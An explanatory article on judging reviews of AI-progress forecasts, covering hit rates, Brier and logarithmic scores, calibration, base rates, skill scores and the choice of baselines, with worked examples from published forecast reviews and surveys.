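# Base rates and question selection in judging personal forecasts of AI progress

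## What does a review of one's own AI forecasts measure?

Forecasting AI progress means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect the world, by some date. Researchers, company heads, investors, hobbyists and essayists all make such forecasts. Some are narrow, such as the best score on a programming test by the end of December. Others are timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as the year in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most timelines run years ahead and can't be checked yet, so readers deciding whom to believe have to rely on forecasts that have already come due. Many forecasters help by publishing a review, which compares their past predictions with what happened.

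A review usually ends in a grade or a number that measures how well one set of forecasts matched events on one set of questions. Readers tend to want to use that score to decide how far to trust the same person's next forecast. To do so, they also need some idea of how hard the questions were and who picked them, which they can't learn from the score alone.

### Three kinds of review

In the simplest kind of review, an author lists predictions and grades them later. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) is typical. Its letter grades range from an F for predicting the death of YouTube to an A+ for predicting lawsuits over AI trained on artists' work.

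The second kind starts from a survey. An organiser writes the questions, many people answer them before the deadline, and somebody then compares the answers with the outcomes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, makes this comparison using the median answers of 421 people who took an AI Digest survey.

The third kind starts with an essay or a scenario that its author may not have meant as a list of predictions. Someone later extracts the claims that events can confirm or refute, and grades them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) took eight predictions from a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible. It marked three as on track, one as wrong and four as not yet settled.

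Survey designers fix the wording of their questions before anyone knows the answers, and respondents have no say in it. Someone who writes a list of predictions picks the questions and usually judges the answers too. A grader working from an essay picks out the predictions after the outcomes are known, and graders can differ a good deal in how many they find. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counted 35 predictions in three years' worth of a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, compared with eight for the whole of Aschenbrenner's essay.

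Lists and essays also tend to say that something will happen without giving a probability, which leaves a reviewer able to do little more than count the predictions that came true. Some authors do give probabilities, as the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra did for the ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and a survey can ask for them.

### Hit rate and Brier score

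A question resolves when somebody settles it as yes, no or a number under its stated criteria. The crudest way to score a batch of resolved questions is the hit rate, the share of predictions graded correct:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{predictions graded correct}}{\text{predictions graded}}$$

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual overview of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

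When forecasters gave probabilities, reviewers usually count a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. This discards most of the information in the forecast. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe someone who gives 51% to every event that goes on to happen and 49% to every event that does not. That person's hit rate is 100%, even though forecasts so close to 50% are of little use.

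The Brier score keeps the probabilities. Write $p_i$ for the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it turned out to be no. Over $N$ questions the score is the mean squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Scores run from 0, for a forecaster who is certain and right every time, to 1, for one who is certain and wrong every time, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5. The 51/49 forecaster scores 0.24, which describes those forecasts much more fairly than 100% does.

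The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figure of the formula above. Some forecasters still use the older scale, so two published Brier scores are directly comparable only if both use the same one.

### Why the scoring rule should be proper

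Brier worried that verification schemes tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by issuing whichever forecast they think will score best, whatever they believe about the weather. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, written for users of the forecasting website, describes a sensible-looking rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average over many rolls. An answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

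The hit rate has the same defect. With a cut-off at 50%, a forecaster who believes that something is 60% likely gets the same score whether they announce 60% or 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general theory, but for the Brier score the proof takes a line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and states $p$. The expected score is

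$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when $p = q$. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. The second term, $q(1-q)$, is the same whatever the forecaster reports. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasting agents, gives it as the lowest expected score available on the question.

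Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and takes its logarithm:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

In this form lower is better, as with the Brier score. Metaculus and others leave off the minus sign, so for them higher is better. In practice, the two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% gets a logarithmic score of 4.6, a forecast of 99.9% gets 6.9, and a forecast of 100% gets an infinite score. The first two get Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, which are almost the same. If the event had happened, moving from 99% to 99.9% would have improved the logarithmic score by only 0.009.

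Both rules favour honest forecasts, but they can rank forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen with different proper rules whenever two forecasters are imperfect, even with unlimited data. A reviewer who chooses the rule after seeing the results may therefore be able to influence which forecaster ranks higher.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. To measure it, a reviewer sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and works out, for each group,

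$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{average stated probability} - \text{share that turned out yes}.$$

If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and about seventy of the events happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little, even though calibration is a real virtue and people often treat it as the main one.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals in which forecasters are asked, for each cardinal, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred wins. A second forecaster follows the politics and gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five is elected. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts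 came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. Anyone who needed to know about the next pope would still prefer the second forecaster, who also has the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

Those two figures also show that a low score is not necessarily evidence of skill. Both are far below the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%, yet the first belongs to someone who had no idea who would win.

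### Base rates and question selection

The first forecaster in the conclave did know the base rate, the share of comparable questions or events that turn out yes. When the base rate is very low or very high, a forecaster can score well by knowing nothing else. *Brier Score*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives "Will it rain in Arizona" as an example of an easy question, because the answer is almost always no. Someone who has never seen a weather map can answer "probably not" every day of the year and get an excellent Brier score.

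The leftover term $q(1-q)$ measures a question's difficulty, in the sense of how badly a well-informed forecaster should expect to score. If the true chance of an event is 50%, a forecaster who knows that chance exactly should expect to score 0.25. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who knows it exactly should expect to score 0.0475. The expected score differs about fivefold between these two questions even when the forecaster's skill is the same. Paleka and colleagues conclude that Brier scores are not comparable across sets of questions with different base rates.

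A low base rate can also make a record look worse than it is. The State of AI Report's hit rate was 48%, but most of its predictions were that a specific, unusual event would happen within a year, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular threshold being crossed, and few such events happen. The State of AI Report rejects the coin flip as a benchmark for this reason, and adds that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well. Getting about half of such predictions right could be a strong record, but how strong depends on how unlikely the events were, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

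Question selection is the process that decides which questions are asked, answered, graded and reported. At each step, easy questions can get in or hard ones can drop out. The writer of a list decides what to put on it, and the 2022 list with the prediction about YouTube also included "The sun rises and the sun falls", which received an A+. That entry was an obvious joke, but less obvious easy predictions count just the same. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario of rapid AI progress in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it found that a passage on how companies train their models had already been true on the day of publication, and called it "an easy one".

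The selection of questions can skew a review even when the reviewer isn't trying to look good. The Aschenbrenner scorecard acknowledges that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, which tilts any such review towards forecasts of quantities and away from strategic claims that may matter more.

Proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities on the questions they answer, but don't correct for which questions they choose. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score sometimes does better by skipping a question, even when they know the exact probability. Two equally knowledgeable and honest people can publish very different scores because one of them answered harder questions.

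### Ten questions about AI

In an invented example, a forecaster answers ten yes/no questions about what will happen in AI over the coming year. The forecaster gives eight of the events a 10% probability each, and none of them happens. The forecaster gives the other two 60% each, and one of them happens.

| Questions | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
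| 8 | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | | | | 0.60 |

Dividing 0.60 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.06. The same steps give a logarithmic score of about 0.23. The hit rate is nine out of ten, because all eight forecasts of 10% and one of the two forecasts of 60% lie on the correct side of 50%.

Calibration is harder to judge from so few questions. In the 10% group, none of the eight events happened. The share among eight questions can only be a multiple of 12.5%, so it could not have been exactly 10%. In the 60% group, one of the two events happened, and 50% is as close to 60% as two questions allow.

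The hit rate barely depends on the probabilities the forecaster gave. If all eight of the 10% forecasts had been 49%, it would still be nine out of ten, but the Brier score would have risen from 0.06 to 0.24. If both 60% forecasts had been 100%, the hit rate would again be unchanged, but the Brier score would have been 0.108 and the logarithmic score infinite. The Brier score does reflect the forecaster's probabilities, but 0.52 of the 0.60 total squared error comes from the two 60% forecasts, and only 0.08 comes from the eight questions on which nothing happened.

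A forecaster with these results could truthfully publish a review reporting nine correct calls out of ten and a Brier score of 0.06. A perfect Brier score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. These figures leave open whether 0.06 is a good score for this set of questions.

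## What would a forecaster with no special insight have scored?

In a podcast interview, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, told the host Julia Galef that the site's forecasts had been on the right side of 50% for 77 of the 81 questions that resolved over about half a year. Its Brier score on those questions was 0.072. Galef replied that the score seemed low, but that she didn't really have a frame of reference for it. *Can you cheat the Brier score?*, a blog post about the exchange, argues that this was a real problem, because a low score is much easier to get on some sets of questions than on others.

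A baseline is a simple forecasting rule that requires no special insight. A reviewer scores it on the same questions as the forecaster and compares the two scores. For yes/no questions, the usual baseline gives every question the same probability, the base rate.

### Always stating the base rate

Suppose a share $b$ of the questions resolve yes, and a forecaster who knows this answers $b$ every time. Each yes costs $(1-b)^2$ and each no costs $b^2$, so the average is

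$$b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)\bigl[(1-b)+b\bigr] = b(1-b).$$

The table compares this with the score of someone who flatly answers "no" (0%) to everything.

| Base rate $b$ | Brier score, always stating $b$ | Brier score, always stating 0% | Hit rate, always saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 95% |

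A base rate of 70% gives the same 0.21 as one of 30%, because swapping yes and no doesn't change the formula's result. Metaculus's score of 0.072 would be no better than the baseline if about 8% of its questions resolved yes, but very good if half of them did.

In the example of ten AI questions, one resolved yes. Someone who answered no to every question would also have got nine out of ten, so the forecaster's hit rate is no evidence of insight. But the forecaster's Brier score of 0.06 is better than the 0.09 from saying 10% every time.

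### The skill score

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. For the ten questions, the result depends heavily on the baseline:

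| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Always 0% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Always 10%, the pooled base rate | 0.09 | 0.33 |

A reviewer could truthfully report that the forecaster removed three-quarters of the error or a third of it, depending on the baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no proper score in a wide class that includes Brier's can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. Skill therefore has no single zero point. They suggest asking forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast, which rules out the coin flip as a baseline in most reviews of AI predictions.

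A stronger baseline can turn an apparently excellent score into a poor one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested language models on 4,974 forecasting questions. The best model working alone had a Brier score of 0.095. Its skill score was 0.62 against a coin flip but −0.25 against the paper's reference, an outside forecast with a Brier score of 0.076.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, would rather use the plain difference between two scores than a skill score. Two of his objections to skill scores are that a skill of 1 requires certainty about every outcome, which nobody can have when events depend partly on chance, and that the ratio is biased in small samples. In his example, two people forecast a quantity and their errors follow the same normal distribution, so neither is better. Over $N$ forecasts, the skill of one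 measured against the other averages $1 - N/(N-2)$. With ten forecasts that is −0.25, although it should be zero. His simulations show a bias for the Brier score too. In the ten-question example, the plain difference is 0.03 in the forecaster's favour against the pooled base rate. That is less intuitive than "a third of the error", but reviewers with only a few dozen questions would do well to publish both the difference and the skill score.

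### Murphy's split: the questions and the forecaster

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide a Brier score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts at probability $p_k$, and a share $\bar y_k$ of them resolve yes. The share over all $N$ questions is $\bar y$. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

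Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall base rate. It depends only on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it. Miscalibration and discrimination depend on the forecasts. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match how often the events happened, and discrimination is the reward for giving different probabilities to groups of events that happened at different rates.

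Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives an easy way to calculate the parts. Replace each stated probability with the frequency actually observed in its group, and score the questions again. In the ten-question example the 10% forecasts become 0% and the 60% forecasts become 50%, which brings the Brier score down from 0.06 to 0.05. The improvement of 0.01 is the miscalibration. The gap between the corrected 0.05 and the pooled baseline's 0.09 is the discrimination, 0.04. So

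$$0.06 = 0.09 + 0.01 - 0.04.$$

The skill score against the pooled base rate is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. Here that is 0.03/0.09, or 0.33 again.

John Finley's nineteenth-century tornado forecasts show why the split is useful. *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008) gives rounded figures for them. Finley made about 2,800 yes/no forecasts and predicted 100 tornadoes. Fifty occurred, of which he had predicted 30. He therefore made 90 mistakes (70 false alarms and 20 misses), while someone who always said no would have made 50. If "yes" means 100% and "no" means 0%, his skill score against the base rate is −0.83. Yet his forecasts were informative, since a tornado followed 30% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. Had he said 30% and 0.7% instead, his skill would have been about 0.17. Finley could discriminate, but he scored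 badly because he treated a 30% chance as a certainty. Authors who make predictions about AI without giving probabilities risk the same penalty.

### How mixed questions create false skill

All of the forecaster's 0.04 of discrimination, which looks like insight into AI, comes from giving low probabilities to eight questions and higher ones to the other two. Within each group, the forecaster gave every question the same probability, and so did not try to distinguish among the eight long shots or between the two open questions.

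Suppose anyone could see beforehand that eight of the questions were easy, about kinds of events that happen 5% of the time, and two were hard, about kinds that happen half the time. A baseline forecast of 5% for the easy questions and 50% for the hard ones would then need no more insight than a forecast of 10% for every question.

| Questions | Baseline's squared error | Forecaster's squared error |
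|---|---|---|
| 8 easy (base rate 5%) | 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 hard (base rate 50%) | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Brier score over all ten | 0.052 | 0.060 |

The forecasts are the same, but the skill score is now 1 − 0.060/0.052, or about −0.15. The new baseline separates the same two groups as the forecaster, so its discrimination is also 0.04, but its miscalibration is only 0.002, compared with the forecaster's 0.01.

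Both Brier scores in the table use actual outcomes. Applying $b(1-b)$ to each group would give the baseline an expected score of 0.088 instead of 0.052, because at a base rate of 5% one of the eight long shots occasionally happens, and this time none did. Comparing the forecaster's actual 0.060 with that expected 0.088 would be unfair to the baseline, since the absence of long shots improved its actual score just as much. The expected scores are 0.092 for the forecaster and 0.088 for the baseline, so the forecaster still does worse, but by a smaller margin. This result also depends on the assumed base rates. If the easy events happened 10% of the time, the skill score would be −0.03, which is effectively zero.

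Weather forecasters ran into this problem long ago. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can know nothing beyond each island's usual climate. Daily temperatures vary around an average of $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. It happens half the time over both islands together, so the conventional baseline is a 50% chance on each island.

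Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days at each value of $\alpha$. The true skill was always zero, but the calculated skill rose steadily as the two climates moved apart. At $\alpha = 1$, the event has a probability of about 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. An islander who always states the local frequency would score about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the pooled baseline, giving an apparent skill of 0.47.

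The same thing happens with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras calculated the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts on which random guessing should get zero, for 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

Hamill and Juras argue in a set of slides that people shouldn't calculate skill relative to the pooled climate, because the varying climate is a hidden variable that readers will mistake for forecasting ability. They accept that people can calculate it that way, and one could defend the pooled figure on those grounds, but their objection seems right for AI reviews too. Knowing that most dramatic one-year predictions fail is useful, but readers of a forecaster's record hope to learn whether the forecaster knows more than that.

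The remedy is to give each kind of question its own base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares the models with a separate base rate in each stratum of its sample. Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median.

Using separate base rates still leaves another distortion. The two hard questions contribute 0.50 of the baseline's total squared error of 0.52, so the skill score depends almost entirely on them. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows only the base rate for the other questions, scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but lowers the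 average score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better.

Averaging the skill scores of the separate groups would weight the questions equally, but it can give extreme results when a baseline has very little error. On the eight easy questions, the forecaster's error of 0.01 is four times the baseline's 0.0025, which gives a skill score of −3. The average over all ten questions would be about −2.4, which is absurdly low for someone who said 10% where 5% was right.

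### When there is no natural base rate

A pooled base rate is at least meaningful when every question is about whether it will rain. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) looks at a US intelligence research agency's tournament with questions on elections, wars, disease and markets. In such a mixture, the share of questions that resolve yes depends on which outcome the writer happened to ask about. For example, the writer could ask "Will the company release the model by June?" or "Will June pass without a release?", and the same event would resolve one yes and the other no.

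This can change a skill score a great deal. If five of the eight easy questions in the ten-question example are reworded so that the expected answer is yes, the forecaster says 90% on those five, and the Brier score is still 0.06. But six of the ten questions now resolve yes, so the pooled baseline's score rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and the skill score from 0.33 to 0.75.

Merkle and Hartman discuss two repairs. The first recodes each question so that "yes" always means a change from the status quo. This works for events such as wars and product launches, but many questions about quantities have no obvious status quo. Their own method randomly reorders each question's possible answers, calculates the split, and averages the results over many repetitions. This keeps the arbitrary labels from affecting the split and leaves everyone's Brier score unchanged.

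They tried this on four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions. The uncertainty term was identical for all four because it depends only on the questions. The system with the best discrimination had the worst overall score because it was also the worst calibrated.

The method's drawback is that its base rate has no real meaning. For yes/no questions, the base rate tends towards 50%, as Merkle and Hartman point out. The method is therefore suitable for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions, but it can't show whether any of them beat an informed baseline. For someone reviewing a personal list of AI predictions, with no other forecasters to compare, using it amounts to returning to the coin flip as a baseline.

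### Base rates taken from the answers

The pooled baseline of 10% had an unfair advantage over the forecaster because it was calculated from the graded outcomes. Nobody could have known at the start of the year that exactly one of the ten questions would resolve yes.

If someone states a constant probability $c$ on every question, the score is

$$\bar y(1-\bar y) + (c-\bar y)^2,$$

so the share that turned out yes, $\bar y$, is always the best constant to have chosen. Someone who had guessed 20% in advance would have scored 0.10, and someone who had guessed 30% would have scored 0.13. Against those baselines the forecaster's skill is 0.40 and 0.54, compared with 0.33 against the baseline with hindsight.

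The advantage is larger when there are fewer questions. If each of $N$ questions independently has a chance $b$ of resolving yes, a baseline built from their outcomes has an expected score of

$$b(1-b)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The baseline's error looks 1% too small with 100 questions, 10% too small with ten and 50% too small with two. With one question, the baseline is always right. Sorting questions into kinds, the remedy for false skill, makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer questions in each group. Hamill and Juras warn that a forecaster's skill may then come out too low. In the ten-question example, base rates taken from each group's own results would be 0% and 50%, and the forecaster's skill would be −0.20.

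Except in very large samples, calculating the baseline from the outcomes also makes the skill score improper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note. Forecasters may therefore score better by misstating their beliefs.

The cleanest solution is to take the base rate from other data, such as how similar questions resolved in earlier years, and to write it down before the new outcomes are known. When there are no such data, a reviewer can leave out each question in turn and calculate its base rate from the rest. For the ten questions, this gives the baseline a score of 0.111 and the forecaster a skill of 0.46. The method is rough with so few questions. The one event that happened gets a base rate of 0%, because none of the other nine happened, and that miss accounts for 90% of the baseline's error.

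Mason describes an alternative that imitates real forecasting more closely. The reviewer sets the baseline for each question using only outcomes known when the forecast was made, and updates it for later forecasts as more questions resolve. Early baselines will be crude, but the forecaster also had only crude information at the time.

Even a fairly calculated average of past outcomes can be too easy to beat if conditions are changing. Siegert looked at forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. The forecasts' error was 36% lower than that of a baseline built from the average climate, but only 23% lower than that of a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature.

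## Which baseline suits a forecast about AI?

The right baseline depends on the question. AI test scores rise quickly, so a baseline that ignores the trend is often very easy to beat. Other things, such as how much the public worries about AI, hardly change from year to year, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. A reviewer can use a flat 50%, the share of past forecasting questions that resolved yes, the status-quo forecast of no change, an extension of the trend, or a crowd's forecast from the same day.

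### A coin flip, or the usual share of yes answers

A flat 50% is a fair baseline when the question writer aimed for an even chance of yes and no, for instance by asking whether a score will end up above or below most people's best guess. Questions about AI more often ask whether something new will happen before a deadline, and the answer is usually no. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a blog post that analysed yes/no questions on the prediction market Manifold, found that about 36% of them resolved yes. The share was 31.8% among the 4,215 questions with an AI tag and 24.4% among the 464 about AI safety. On PredictionBook, an older forecasting site for hobbyists, about 41% of the questions answered by its least active users resolved yes.

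These rates set a slightly stricter test than 50%. Someone who answered 31.8% to every AI question on Manifold would have had a Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. With a rate of 41%, the score would be 0.242. The old questions also need to resemble the new ones. Manifold's total includes 6,082 questions about New Year's resolutions, which are no guide to AI, and only 16% of them resolved yes. For a list of long shots, such as particular company takeovers within a year, even 31.8% would be much too high, and so too easy to beat. This baseline is seldom too hard to beat, unless the reviewer calculates it from the questions under review.

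### No change

The status-quo forecast uses the latest known value for a number and assigns 0% to any change from the present state for a yes/no question. It is a fair baseline for quantities that drift without a clear direction, such as answers to an opinion poll.

"No change" is usually too weak a baseline for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasting questions typically ask for the best score that any system has reached by some date, and that record can't fall unless the test itself changes. "No change" is therefore the lowest possible outcome, and almost any modest guess above it will be closer to the actual result.

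A baseline that gives every rare event a 0% chance can look unbeatable. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. If neither happens, someone who said 0% to both will have a perfect score and Cotra won't, even if her probabilities were exactly right. A reviewer can't tell from one year of such questions which forecast was better, and shouldn't count the worse score as a defeat for the forecaster.

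### Extending a trend

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also show how a trend baseline works. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes about half the time. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would take it to about 19 hours, so the trend implied slightly less than that by the end of the year.

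Cotra forecast 24 hours, because progress might recently have sped up. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. If so, the trend and her forecast were both far too low, and her forecast was closer only because she had added a few hours to the trend.

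A trend is a fair baseline when there are several years of measurements and no obvious reason for growth to change. It is too weak when growth is speeding up, and too strong if the reviewer picks the best-fitting trend after seeing the outcome. The reviewer has a lot of latitude in that choice, since assuming three doublings instead of two would have given 39 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one turned out to be right.

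The scale used to measure progress also matters. Todd admits he underrated how a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rose from 10% to 20% in the past year, adding the same number of points gives 30% next year, while doubling it again gives 40%. Doubling can't continue for long, since no score can exceed 100%.

Some forecasts simply extend a trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, stood at 154 in January and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's forecast of 169 for December roughly continues that trend. Even if it proves accurate, it can't show that she knew more than someone who just extended the trend line.

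### The crowd on the day of the forecast

A crowd forecast is the median or average of many people's answers, or the price in a prediction market. Copying it takes no insight, but it combines the knowledge of everyone who took part. A large, well-informed crowd is therefore the hardest of these baselines to beat. It is too strict a test of whether someone knows anything at all, because a forecaster who only matches it may still know a great deal.

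Small or new markets are much weaker baselines. A post on Manifold's AI questions found that the market's skill score against the base rate was 0.165 three days after a question opened, 0.312 halfway to its resolution and 0.637 three days before it resolved. The post concludes that when a question takes a year to resolve, the price in its first days carries essentially no information beyond the base rate. The exact numbers are doubtful because the author left out questions that had fewer than three traders or resolved within a week, and nobody could have known which questions those would be when they opened. A commenter raised this problem, and the author accepted the criticism and planned to take the post down.

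Crowd forecasts become more skilled over a question's lifetime, so a reviewer must compare a personal forecast with the crowd forecast from the same day. In early 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gave a crowd forecast of 65.7% for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* later gave 42.4%, and the outcome was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the crowd forecast was 70.3% at first and later 82.6% in Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, and the outcome was 82%. Almost anyone's January forecast would look bad compared with either of the later figures.

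### Does a new technology have a base rate?

One objection is that a new technology has no base rate. To judge a forecast of when an AI system will first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, a reviewer could look at how often human mathematicians solve such problems, how quickly AI passed earlier milestones, or how often bold predictions about AI come true. These comparisons give very different answers, and the data don't show which one is right.

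A baseline can be any rule that anyone could have followed at the time, so the objection is correct only about baselines that are frequencies. Other options include extending a trend, which requires a series of past measurements, and using a crowd forecast, which requires only people willing to answer. Another is Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has rarely or never happened.

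These substitutes can still be very wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His squared error on this question is 0.86, close to the maximum of 1, yet he was probably less wrong than the typical researcher in the survey. Doing better than a poor baseline is only weak evidence of insight, so reviewers should publish the baseline's error next to the comparison.

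### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a good test of these baselines because its organisers recorded the starting values. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. Among the benchmarks, RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to fix, and OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks. Two more questions covered the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. The starting values, medians and outcomes below are from Epoch AI.

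| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of "no change" | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 (9.2) | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 (16.7) | 0.7 |
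| Revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.245 | 1.375 |

The median forecast beat "no change" on six of the seven questions. It was clearly more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, even though it was too low on both. On public concern, its error was more than five times that of "no change", because respondents expected a surge of worry that did not happen.

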